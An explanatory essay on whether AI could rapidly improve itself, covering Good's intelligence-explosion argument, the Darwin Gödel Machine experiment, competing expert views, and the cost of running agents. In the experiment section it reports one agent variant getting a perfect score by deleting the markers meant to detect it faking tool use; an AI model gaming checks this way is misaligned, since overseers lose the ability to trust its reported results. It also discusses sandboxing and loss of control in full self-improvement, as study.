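# Arguments against rapid AI self-improvement that depend on conditions likely to change

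## How AI could improve itself, and how to tell a passing limit from a lasting one

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. The classic argument for it comes from the mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century (reprinted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*),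 but nobody did.

Many people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly argue from facts about present systems. AI agents, programs that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, are expensive to run. Their gains are clearer on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) than elsewhere. Experimenters keep them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what they can reach. And an agent that rewrites its own code still runs on a model it did not train, which seems to limit how good it can get.

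Each of these facts is a premise that some argument for slow self-improvement depends on. Premises about present systems can stop being true. When one does, the argument fails, though its conclusion may still be right for another reason. Anyone who relies on such an argument should know roughly how long its premises are likely to hold.

### The loop

The feedback loop has three steps. First, an AI system does some research by writing code, running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. Second, some of that research produces better AI, perhaps through a more efficient training method or a better tool. Third, the builders use the better AI for research, where it does more in a week than the old one did or completes tasks the old one could not, and the loop repeats.

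The self-improvement loop can fail at any step. The AI may be too expensive to use in quantity, or unable to do the part of research that matters. Its research may yield little. Or the AI may improve in ways that don't help it do research, as when a system gets better only at a particular set of coding puzzles.

How much comes back on each turn matters a great deal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed Good's argument as a question about returns on reinvested thinking, and borrowed a number from nuclear physics to explain it: k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. Apply the same idea to AI. Suppose one unit of improvement leads, a turn later, to k further units, and those lead to k² more. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which for k below 1 comes to 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.5 the loop doubles the original gain and then peters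 out. With k at 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten and peters out. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. (In reality k would not stay constant, and how it changes as researchers use up the easy ideas is the problem of returns to research.)

The reactor also shows that k alone does not determine the speed of growth. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6%, emerged after a delay. Had k been 1.0006 without them, Yudkowsky notes, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration and not as evidence about AI, which seems right. But the same distinction applies to AI, because a limit on self-improvement can either reduce the gain from each cycle or make each cycle take longer. Even with large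 gains per cycle, self-improvement is slow if every cycle needs months of training.

### What is it that improves?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. The complaint is fair because people use the phrase for at least three different things, and a few definitions are needed to distinguish them.

A base model is a trained network used as the starting point for an agent or for further training. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, which ordinarily doesn't change the weights. The scaffold is the code, prompts, and tools (such as a file editor or a command line) that turn the model into an agent.

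An AI can improve its scaffold, for example by writing itself a better file editor or adding a step in which it checks its own answer. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as typically fast and easy to reverse.

An AI can also help change a model's weights, for instance by generating the data or feedback the model trains on. Ren and colleagues treat this as the slower and more stable route, because the improvement is stored in the weights and carries over to many tasks.

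A company can also use its current AI to build its next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase. People still chose most of the goals. In this case an organisation with staff, chips and a budget improves, rather than a model rewriting itself, and its next model may be a new network altogether. Of the three, this is the closest to what Good had in mind and the hardest to observe from outside.

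Mixing these up leads to mistakes in both directions. An agent that doubles its score by rewriting its tools has not shown that it could train a better model. Nor do that agent's limits apply to a company that trains a new model several times a year and can give the agent a better one each time. Most published research covers the more limited kinds of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all studied improvement against a fixed outside standard, usually with people auditing the outcome. Only 139 dealt specifically with AI doing research. The paper adds that outsiders can see practice inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish, so the count probably understates the most advanced work.

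### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment small enough to examine in full, and all four of the familiar reassurances appear in it. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. No realistic AI system can produce such proofs. The experiment replaced proof with trial and selection, changing the agent, testing it, and keeping it if it still worked.

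The experiment began with a deliberately simple coding agent that had two tools, a command line and a file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The agent could rewrite its own Python code, including its tools, its prompts and the order of steps it followed in a task. It could not change anything else, including the weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the process for choosing which variants would be used to produce new ones.

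In each round, the system picked a parent agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs of the parent's failures and proposed one improvement, which the parent then implemented in its own code. The system tested the resulting child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it passed, and on a further 140 if it ranked near the top. Any child that ran and could still edit code went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

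The rule for picking parents balanced success against neglect. An agent's weight in the draw was

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that scores 20% and has no children gets about 0.047. But by the time the better agent has nine children its weight has dropped to 0.05, and the weak, untried agent is almost as likely to be the next parent. This turned out to matter. The ancestry of the best agent passed through two that did worse than their own parents.

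After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks the team used from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had given itself an editor that could show selected lines and replace single passages of text, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

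Self-improvement in the strict sense made a measurable but modest contribution to this gain. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so better agents never used their skill to build the next generation. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. Of the 30 points the full system gained, 19 therefore came from ordinary automated search and 11 from letting the improver itself improve. This comparison slightly favors the full system, which cost about $22,000 to run, against about $10,000 for the version with a fixed modifier. A version that always built on its latest agent and kept no archive reached only 23.0%, and one that always chose the top scorer as parent reached 39.7%. The paper reports repeat runs only for Polyglot.

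### Four reassurances in one experiment

A sceptic in 2025 could find plenty of comfort in these results.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or roughly $275 for each new agent, and nearly half of the new agents lacked even the basic ability to edit code. That is too expensive for an intelligence explosion. Zhang and colleagues answered that costs should fall as models improve and computing gets cheaper. The price already varied enormously with the test and the model. Evaluating an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench with Claude and about $5 on Polyglot with a smaller OpenAI model.

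Also, the gains were measured on benchmarks, and the design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since self-modification is a coding task. Some of the improvement carried over to Polyglot, a test that the agent evolved on SWE-bench had never seen. It scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. But when the team used the system to stop agents from pretending to use tools, one variant got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the team used to detect the pretence.

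Every agent also ran in a sandbox under strict time limits. Its command line had no internet connection, only a local copy of common software packages. Nobody used the resulting agents for real development work. An agent isolated this way cannot rent more computers or collect new data.

The base model was also frozen, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that the system was "inherently limited" by it. When they moved the finished agent onto a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score rose to 59.5% with no further search. The starting agent scored 19.0% on the same newer model. So the scaffold and the model had both limited the agent's performance, and someone outside the loop could raise the model's limit with a single substitution.

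Anthropic reports that models have since saturated SWE-bench, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish better systems from worse ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes some later systems that can edit their own procedure for making modifications, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves agents together with their evaluators. The older experiment is still useful because its limits are all easy to see and are of quite different kinds.

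### Prices, choices, and how research works

The $22,000 is a price. Premises about prices and quantities, such as what a task costs, how many chips exist, or how long a task an agent can finish, can be expressed as numbers that usually have a measurable trend. We can use that trend to estimate, at least roughly, when a number will reach a given level.

Zhang and colleagues chose to isolate their agents in a sandbox. Another team could choose otherwise at any time, and no trend would predict that decision. It helps to ask who made such a choice, why they made it, and whether the reason will last. The sandbox was there for safety, and cheaper computing does nothing to weaken that reason. The team kept the model frozen for a different reason. They envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but put this off because training is so computationally intensive. They also didn't let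 the agent control the selection of parents, because their budget was limited. Choices made because of cost will tend to be dropped when the cost falls.

Other premises are about how research works, and these are the ones that could last. One example is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If a tenth of the work of AI research must go at human speed, then making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. Anthropic has already run into this, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. A premise of this sort may well be false, or true of one stage of the technology and not of the next. The share of work that must go at human speed could also shrink. When such a premise fails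 can't be learned from price lists, so somebody has to study how the research actually gets done.

The reassurance drawn from benchmarks does not fit neatly as either a passing limit or a lasting one. Developers choose which test to optimise against and could choose a different one. But whether skill at a fixed test amounts to skill at research depends on what research involves, and a better score on the same test would not settle that.

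### Putting a date on it

For prices and quantities the arithmetic is short. Let g be the factor by which the quantity changes each year, and F the total factor by which it has to change before the premise fails. After t years the quantity has changed by a factor of g^t. Set that equal to F, take logarithms, and the time needed is

t = ln F / ln g.

Suppose a sceptic grants that a run like the one above would be worrying at $2,200 instead of $22,000. The cost must fall tenfold, so F is 10. If it falls threefold a year, g is 3, and t is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. (Both the threshold and the rate are only for illustration.)

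The date changes little with F. If a second sceptic will not worry until the price reaches $220, a tenth of the first sceptic's threshold, the date is only 2.1 years later. The date depends much more on g. If costs fall by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same tenfold drop takes 5.7 years. The rate g also has to describe the cost of a complete run. The better agents in the 2025 experiment cost more to run than the one they started from, so the cost of a complete run could fall by less than threefold in a year even if the price of a fixed amount of inference fell threefold.

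The formula's main weakness is that the rate of a trend can change. According to Anthropic's account, the length of software task that AI systems can complete had been doubling every seven months, and then began to double roughly every four. A tenfold increase takes 23 months at the old rate and about 13 at the new one, so a forecast based on the old rate would have set the date about ten months too late.

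Trends can also slow. Anthropic grants that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, and it names chip fabrication and the growth of the electricity grid as possible causes. It considers this unlikely, though it has a stake in the question. The formula doesn't account for such a slowdown, so it makes sense to run it with both the slowest and the fastest rates of recent years, which gives a range of dates, and to run it again whenever the rate changes.

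## Three views of how fast self-improvement could go

People can accept the same trends and still disagree about where they lead, because they picture AI research differently. Some expect AI to make research much easier without causing runaway progress. Others think the abilities AI still lacks are the next ones it will gain. A group of experts who met in 2025 to compare the two positions found it hard to name evidence that would settle the disagreement in advance.

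### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert still concedes more than many sceptics would, writing that AI is already automating the engineering side of AI development and will go on to automate basic research on models, such as choosing their training settings and architectures. Lambert also writes that AI might become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers.

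Lambert says a runaway loop must meet three conditions. It must be closed, so that models keep producing better models. It must amplify itself, so that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the one before. And it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three, hence the term "lossy". In the chain-reaction model, a k of exactly 1 produces linear progress, since every turn adds as much as the last. Growing chip budgets also drive progress, so steady progress is compatible with a k well below 1.

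Lambert doesn't match frictions to conditions, but they correspond fairly well. The loop stays open because people control the money. An AI company raises capital, earns revenue from its chips and spends enormous sums on research, and somebody has to decide which projects get the chips. Lambert calls this friction small but permanent. Today, agents make local improvements that use less than $1 million of computing a day. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI models to experiment with from end to end.

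The loop doesn't amplify itself because the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. But lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and a model that improves at some tasks doesn't necessarily get better at building models. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a finished product, is in the last 1–3% of performance. The best researchers get many ideas to work together while tracking many measures at once. Lambert also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for good model designs but never changed Lambert's daily work as a doctoral student.

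An earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), gives an example from Lambert's own work. While building the Tülu 3 models, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic data for teaching models to follow instructions also improved their mathematics and reasoning, an effect nobody was optimising for. Lambert calls this a lucky find and thinks much of AI research depends on exploring data and following hunches.

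Efficiency drops as companies add agents. Copies of one model tend to come up with the same solutions, and somebody has to give them all something to do. A researcher with three or four agents gains a lot, Lambert argues. Few people get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon enough. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the loss. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and n agents divide up the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

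1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If s were 5%, an illustrative figure, a hundred agents would speed up the work about 17 times, and ten thousand agents just under 20 times.

Lambert's argument draws on what Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake: the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert also makes a testable prediction. If a little more research computing produced extremely rapid progress, companies would put research far ahead of serving customers. Lambert expected the opposite in 2025, with research taking a falling share of computing power and inference for users taking a rising one. A falling research share would fit Lambert's view, though a company that expected such rapid progress might still serve customers to pay for its chips.

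### What stands in for human judgement

Salvaggio reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a system could detect its own improvement. Every improvement loop needs a signal of what counts as better, so it depends on that signal being able to replace a person's judgement. This has worked in coding and mathematics, where developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the kind of text that led to correct ones. But success there doesn't show that models are improving at all the other skills they would need in order to improve themselves.

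This is why Salvaggio objects to the word "self". Only a particular automated substitute for a particular judgement improves, and that substitute can be no better than its signal. Salvaggio argues that a closed system with no way to change direction behaves like a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Amplification needs variety, but the agents all have the same training, so their choices converge.

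Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave agents six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing to answer them. The papers' authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers outright. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The sample of two papers is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

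Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), discuss the implications separately in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect quick progress wherever a computer can check success, such as in making existing systems cheaper and faster, but they don't expect it to turn into broad self-improvement. They also warn that a bottleneck may not become apparent until an earlier one is removed. For example, hardly anyone worried about electricity for data centres before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate and say they sought collaborators who didn't all share it.

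### Mostly perspiration

*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic, addresses the sceptics' best argument, that people still choose which problems to work on and that this choice may matter most. Favaro and Clark reply that flashes of insight are rare in AI. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this kind of work.

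On this view, large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast a laboratory can run experiments, how many it can run at once, and how soon it gets the results. Lambert thinks research still depends mainly on intuition and managing complexity. This may be the deepest disagreement between the two camps, and it is at least as much about how AI research has always worked as about AI itself.

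In the more cautious of Anthropic's two readings of its evidence, Claude never acquires good research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. People spend most of their time setting directions, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person steers far more research than before. Anthropic says that even this implies compounding acceleration. But Amdahl's law limits the total speedup, to twentyfold if direction-setting is 5% of the work. For research to speed up further, people would have to set directions faster or do a smaller share of the work.

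In the bolder reading it does shrink, because AI is bad at taste for a while and then learns it, much as it learned to explain jokes. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen poorly and taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a second set, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but they started well short of a good researcher on a good day.

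A person can hold this view and still think that today's systems lack something important. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030. Clark, in an essay that akiranin quotes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

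### Anthropic's three scenarios

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls. Chips or electricity might run short, or more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In the second case, progress would have to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. Even if capabilities stopped improving, Anthropic expects large changes as more people use existing models. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, more than people could quickly patch. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it can measure has slowed yet.

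In another view, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic believes the evidence points to this view. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so its staff would do only 1% to 0.1% of the total. Bottlenecks would keep appearing, and Anthropic's employees already have more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

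The last scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which people would mostly oversee and verify. The supply of computing power, or the rate at which AI systems find ways to use it better, would set the pace. Favaro and Clark are least certain about safety in this scenario. Capable and well-behaved models might solve problems that people have not, or the occasional misbehaviour of present models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

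Anthropic and Lambert disagree less than the slogans suggest. Both expect people to keep choosing research directions for some time while AI does more and more of the other work. They disagree about how much this arrangement will speed up progress, and about whether it will last or lead to full automation.

### The workshop that compared them

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for researchers, policy experts and forecasters from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of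 people in at least some key areas. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now.

The participants kept talking past one another, because they had different models of research in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four.

- Explosion: AI takes over a growing share of research. At first it adds perhaps 20% to productivity, then it multiplies productivity by 10, by 100 and by 1,000, and the faster progress soon clears away any bottleneck.
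- Fizzle: automation spreads in the same way, but research yields too little for the gains to compound, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- Amdahl's law: AI automates some activities, such as coding and running experiments, and never manages others, such as devising whole research programmes. Those hold back the rest.
- Expanding pie: each time AI takes over some work, further progress turns out to need a new kind of contribution that only people can make. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

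The explosion model and the Amdahl's law model can use the same arithmetic, but they differ on how far the human share of the work will fall. If automated work takes no time, a 20% gain in productivity means that people still do about 83% of the original work, and gains of 10, 100 and 1,000 times mean that they do 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to dominate thinks the human share will stop falling at, say, 30%. Both models predict the same data while the share is falling from 83% to 30%.

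Toner and colleagues found the same problem in the arguments, since each side could explain away evidence against it. At the time, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One person could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and another as a flaw in the software tools that would soon disappear. People who expect fast progress also count the growing list of tasks that AI has automated as steps towards automating everything. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks came first because they were unusually easy to describe and to mark, so faster progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

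The evidence that would best distinguish between these views may also arrive late. Toner and colleagues point out that data on the hardest parts of research, such as setting a strategy, might not appear until shortly before full automation. They still want much better data, most of which only AI companies hold.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. Some thought it was obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, even fast self-improvement inside a company would take a while to affect the rest of the world.

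### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, soon after the workshop. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so many of the researchers evidently think self-improvement is possible and dangerous but will not be explosive.

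Computing power came up most often as a limit, in 11 interviews, followed by data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can generate any number of ideas. A doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

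Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through incremental improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories remember the arguments made two and four years earlier for why progress would stop, and that those arguments turned out to be false. A professor said that academics treat criticism as proof of competence. Interviewees also noted that believers tend to move to the companies, and sceptical interviewees added that companies have investors to impress. People at the frontier companies have better information but also more at stake, so it is hard to know how much weight their confidence deserves.

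These numbers also don't measure opinion in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people without random selection, and found ten of the 25 they interviewed through recommendations and professional connections. One author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many researchers accept each one.

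They are more hopeful than the workshop on one point. In 22 interviews, people discussed milestones they expected or evidence that would change their minds. Several mentioned the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Interviewees put it at one or two hours, and a company researcher guessed that reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR had found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is three or four of those doublings in under a year. The debate continued. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made a sceptic's case in September, and Salvaggio followed in November. The two camps seem to disagree more about what the trend leads to than about the trend itself.

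### Where the views part

The case for slow self-improvement draws on these premises, and people who expect a fast loop dispute all of them or think they will soon stop being true:

1. Running agents in the quantity that a fast loop needs costs too much. Anthropic replies that carrying out research now costs almost nothing in human time, while granting that it still costs computing power.
2. Gains on benchmarks with fixed scores don't carry over to real research. Lambert regards popular benchmarks as training goals that companies deliberately pursue.
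3. AI can't see a long project through or choose a good research question. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues had reviewed support this, and Anthropic's results on next steps suggest that the gap is closing.
4. Companies will keep agents in sandboxes and ration their access to tools and chips. A professor told Field and colleagues that companies will instead try to remove people from the loop once people slow it down.
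5. The base model and its data set a ceiling that no amount of clever scaffolding can lift.
6. Experiments need more computing power, and training more time, than companies can spare. In Anthropic's last scenario computing power still limits the pace after AI has taken over the research.
7. Each improvement takes more research than the one before. Allen's complexity brake and the fizzle model both depend on this.
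8. AI isn't yet speeding up AI research by much. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Salvaggio reports and questions, points the other way.

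## The cost of running AI agents

A sceptic can accept that agents could be very good at research and still argue that they cost too much to run. Agents in a self-improvement loop have to try many ideas, most of which fail, and each attempt takes many calls to a model. If those calls cost more than the researchers they replace, a company is better off hiring people. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, which shows why the argument looked sound in 2025.

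### What goes into the bill

Companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The cost of a finished piece of work depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens in an attempt, the number of attempts it takes to succeed, and the cost of finding out whether an attempt succeeded. Put together,

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate = (P × T + G) / p,

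where P is the price per token, T the tokens per attempt, G the cost of grading an attempt, and p the success rate. An agent that uses $10 of tokens per attempt, costs $5 to grade and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $60 per success. Raising its success rate to one half would save as much as halving the token bill and the grading bill together.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but often they aren't. An agent that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again, and paying for more attempts won't help. The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Automatic tests can grade a bug fix for almost nothing. To grade a research idea, a laboratory may have to train a model with it or ask an expert to spend a day reviewing the write-up, and then G can exceed the cost of all the tokens. Safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it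 covers, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by the newsletter The Rundown AI, though this varies a lot with the kind of work.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a blog post for the chipmaker Nvidia, cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. This is largely because an agent's input at each step includes everything it has read and written so far. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million input tokens in total.

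Caching reduces this computation. The chips store intermediate results for the text the model has already read, so the model doesn't have to process it again. But the chips must fetch those results from memory for every new token the model writes, and the stored results grow with the transcript. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates what the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million for requests with 128,000, which is more like an agent deep in a task. Making the input 16 times as long cut the output by a factor of 40.

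The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents on an open-source project for 30 days. The bill covered 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request and a little over $2 per million tokens. If all hundred agents ran day and night, each cost about $18 an hour.

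### Cheaper tokens and expensive models

Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so a tenfold drop takes between four months and about a year. Some of the fall probably comes from competing sellers accepting thinner margins, but buyers save either way. New chips should reduce costs further. Koparkar reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems cut the cost per token 35-fold compared with the GB300, on recordings of real coding agents at work. Nvidia was measuring its own product, so typical savings may well be smaller.

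All of this concerns the price of a fixed level of ability, but researchers at a frontier company usually want the newest model. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If demand keeps outpacing supply, Epoch expects the price of frontier capabilities to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

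People are also using many more tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user's token output in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. The figure measures tokens per person rather than per task, so it combines the effects of longer tasks and more agents running at once.

The cost of a piece of research therefore falls quickly once any agent can do it, while the cost of working with the best agents may not fall at all. How much this matters for self-improvement depends on the work. If the agents mostly write routine code and tune settings, last year's level of ability is enough and now costs a fraction of what it did, but the company has to pay for the newest model if the work needs all of that model's judgement.

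### Do agents cost more per hour as they get better?

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointed out that METR's trend in time horizons leaves out what the performance cost. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of the added cost, but the cost of the best performance had quite possibly been rising exponentially too.

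To compare rising costs with the growing length of tasks, Ord defined an hourly cost, which is the cost of using a model on a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the time a human would take to do that task. If time horizons and the cost of a task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same, and agents remain as competitive with people as before.

METR had published a chart of how each model's time horizon rises as its budget per task grows. Every model's curve eventually flattens, while people show no diminishing returns, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the model's hourly cost is lowest, and beyond it extra money brings diminishing returns. At the "saturation point", a 10% larger budget lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

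At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near their limits. Grok 4 went up to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The o3 model reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

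Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, and that the prices for the OpenAI models seemed to be estimates based on the older o1, perhaps several times too high.

A more serious problem is that Ord divides a spending limit by a time horizon, and most tasks cost far less than the limit. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, which are the ones that need the big budget. The result is something like the price of a four-hour task divided by 1.6 hours. METR's public data on individual runs provide a more direct measure. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, yet it needs a limit of more than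 $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. Across models, Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

In the same data, successful runs near a frontier model's horizon cost roughly 3% as much as the human work would have, and that share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. Even if a company had refused to spend more than 1/32 of the human cost on any task, the length of task that models could complete half the time would still have doubled about every three months.

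These figures somewhat understate what agents cost, because among tasks of any given length, models tend to succeed at the cheaper ones. Including the failed runs makes some reasoning models look more expensive, but it doesn't produce an upward trend. Ord's worry is most plausible for a company that wants to push a model to the very end of its range, as one trying to automate research might. Even then, Ord expects the barrier to last only until prices come down. For ordinary software tasks within a model's range, the claim that agents cost more than people is false.

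### When failure is the expensive part

*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model, offers a version of the cost argument that cheaper tokens don't answer. It uses another of Ord's ideas, that an agent's reliability has a half-life. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, and completes tasks of length h half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length L is then 2^(−L/h). If each attempt costs c per hour of task, a success costs

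c × L × 2^(L/h),

while a person earning w an hour costs w × L. The agent is cheaper only when

L < h × log₂(w/c).

The price appears only inside the logarithm, so lowering it has a limited effect. An agent whose attempts cost 3% of a human wage beats the person on cost for tasks up to about 5 times its time horizon. Making tokens ten times cheaper raises that limit only to about 8.4 times, while doubling the time horizon doubles it. *Agent economics* concludes that reliability is almost all that matters, and that improving it will take a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Some people think such a breakthrough is 5 to 20 years away.

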